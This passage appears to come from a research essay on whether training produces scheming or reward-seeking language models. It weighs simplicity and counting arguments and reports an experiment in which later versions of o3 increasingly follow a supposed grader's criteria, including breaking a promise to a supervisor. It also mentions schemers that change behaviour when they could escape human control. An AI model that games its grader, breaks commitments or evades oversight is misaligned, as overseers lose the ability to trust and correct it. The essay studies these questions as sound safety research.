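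Counting weight settings raises the same issue, but researchers can estimate the count in small networks. Elliott and colleagues did this for Cheese in the Corner and found that the proxy goal was simpler by their measure. Their theory also implies that if two policies earn the same reward in every training level, the learner should prefer the simpler one, however much data it has seen.

Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting has a weakness too. Developers can detect an overfitted network by testing it on new data from the same source, but that test can't detect a proxy goal that leads to the same behaviour on that data. The CoinRun agent generalised well to new levels of the kind it had trained on, even though its goal was wrong. So although the success of deep learning is strong evidence against arguments that count functions, it is weak evidence that networks learn the intended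 goal.

In comments on a draft, Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a "hazy" counting argument more convincing than the strict one. The hazy argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope answer that researchers once had a similar hazy argument for expecting overfitting, and experiments proved them wrong. That history is a good reason not to derive a probability from the hazy argument, but scheming is still worth investigating, since it took experiments to settle the question about overfitting.

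Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a separate goal that we could swap for another. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. This system has an explicit objective. If it searched through vastly more plans, they expect it would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as constantly cleaning the room and never operating. They don't expect it to start blackmailing people to prevent lawsuits.

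This is a reasonable objection to treating a goal as a short label attached to a general-purpose planner. But unintended goals are still a problem, because a system can consistently pursue the wrong thing without such a label. Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' choices from simple scores, without assuming anything about how the agents represented their goals.

### Simple by which measure?

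The first premise has good support in small networks trained on labelled examples, but less in reinforcement learning. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compared the two kinds of training on a decision task, using small networks whose activity feeds back into itself. Training on labelled examples tended to produce the simplest stable patterns of activity, while training on rewards tended to produce richer patterns that kept oscillating, especially when the evidence for a decision was ambiguous. Spreading the initial weights more widely made the oscillations much more common under reinforcement learning but had almost no effect on the networks trained on labelled examples.

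These results don't contradict what Elliott and colleagues found, because a simple pattern of activity is not the same as a simple goal. But they make it risky to assume that a bias measured in one kind of training carries over to another.

The choice of simplicity measure can also reverse the prediction about schemers. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, but Belrose and Pope note that a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape human control. A schemer with a one-word goal could therefore be simple by description length but complex by smoothness.

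We could avoid this conflict by calling a goal simple whenever training is likely to produce it. But then the third premise would just be that training is likely to produce an unintended goal, which is the conclusion.

### Models that side with their grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. Getting high scores from the grader is a plausible proxy goal for a language model, because a model with this goal behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these two goals by changing what models believe about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs affect its behaviour.

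They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. If each copy adopts the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader's criteria rather than the users' preferences.

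The documents had to describe opposing preferences because when they described only one party's preference, models often inferred that other parties shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's style to please users. The documents also avoided describing AI models that followed the preferences, so that the fine-tuned copies couldn't just imitate those models.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

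They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other.

The clearest example involved honesty. The model had promised something to a supervisor and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. These are the percentages of attempts in which it broke the promise:

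| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second, and in the late version they were about 68 times as high. Both sets of documents reduced the early version's promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The separate percentages are therefore hard to interpret, but the widening gap between them is still good evidence that the model's beliefs about its grader came to matter more.

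The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without making it more reward-seeking.

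The o3 results support the second premise, since two goals that normally lead to the same behaviour led to different behaviour when the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They also show a limit of the usual remedy, more varied training. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns full reward in every new environment, so variety alone cannot correct it. If the grader makes mistakes, the two goals do lead to different behaviour in some environments, but there the model earns more reward by pleasing the grader.

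### Simpler, or reinforced more often?

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. This explanation depends on how often training reinforces the strategy, so it would hold even if the strategy were complicated.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

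An invented example shows why. Suppose a model has 30 rounds of training, and each round that rewards a habit doubles its odds against the model's ordinary behaviour. A trick that works in only one environment starts with odds of 1 to 100. The habit of working out what the grader will reward starts with odds of 1 to a million, but it works in every environment.

If all 30 rounds are in one environment, both habits double 30 times. The trick ends with odds of about 11 million to 1 and the general habit with about 1,100 to 1, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the rounds are split equally among ten environments, the trick doubles only three times and ends with odds of 8 to 100. The general habit still doubles 30 times and becomes far more common than the trick, even though the calculation takes no account of simplicity.

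*Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in a toy model. Reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate in the end if training is more varied. But a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also works across environments and isn't reward-seeking. The same could be true of honesty, or of doing what the user asks, wherever graders reward them. Variety favours general strategies over local ones, but it doesn't determine which general strategy a model learns.

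Measurements from real training also fit an explanation based on reinforcement. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts changes in a language model's behaviour without a measure of simplicity. It uses how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much more reward that behaviour earned than the alternatives. It sets the single learning constant using one training run and compares the predictions with results from 318 runs.

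Simplicity could still affect how common a behaviour is at the start of reinforcement learning. Training can only reward behaviours the model tries, so a behaviour that starts out common can be rewarded more often and become even more common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how much these initial differences can matter. But a behaviour may also start out common because it appeared often in the training text, or because it resembles something the model has already learned.

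A preference for shorter descriptions would also lead varied training to favour general strategies. Suppose each environment needs its own tactic, which takes 50 bits to describe, while a general rule for working out what the grader wants takes 5,000 bits. With more than 100 environments, the general rule is shorter than all the separate tactics combined. Evidence that variety favours general strategies therefore doesn't show whether simplicity or frequent reinforcement is responsible. Redwood Research mentions both as reasons why training might favour a single goal that applies in every context.

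Researchers could test whether simplicity or reinforcement better explains which strategy a model learns by keeping the environments the same and changing how often training rewards each of two equally successful strategies. If reinforcement decides the outcome, the model should favour the strategy rewarded more often, but if simplicity does, the change should make little difference. Reinforcement is currently the better-supported explanation because it accounts for the growth of reward-seeking late in o3's training. According to Elliott and colleagues' theory, a preference for simple policies should instead be strongest early in training.

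### When the intended goal is simple too

The CoinRun agent started training with no concept of a coin, so to learn to seek coins it also had to learn to recognise them. A language model has already learned about honesty, promises and what people want from an assistant, so the intended goal may also need only a short description in terms of these concepts.

Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to represent its user, its developer and its grader, because each has a distinct role in the model's situation. If so, the goals "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" have about equally short descriptions. The first may even be easier to follow, since users usually state what they want, while a model often has to infer what a grader will check.

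Emergent misalignment gives some indirect support for this view. Fine-tuning can spread bad behaviour across many situations by drawing on a character the model has already learned, and the same process might spread good behaviour. OpenAI tested this by using a small amount of reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and education. It found evidence that such training can have broad benefits.

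This is encouraging, but a reward-seeking model could also score well on tests of honesty and fairness if it believed graders reward those traits. To find out whether the trained model's good behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, researchers would need to change those beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

Even if the intended goal is the simplest, errors in grading may cancel its advantage. Suppose its description is 10 bits shorter than that of pleasing the grader. Under Solomonoff's weights, the intended goal then starts out about a thousand times as likely. If each task on which the grader rewards the wrong answer doubles the relative weight of pleasing the grader, the two goals are equally likely after ten such tasks.
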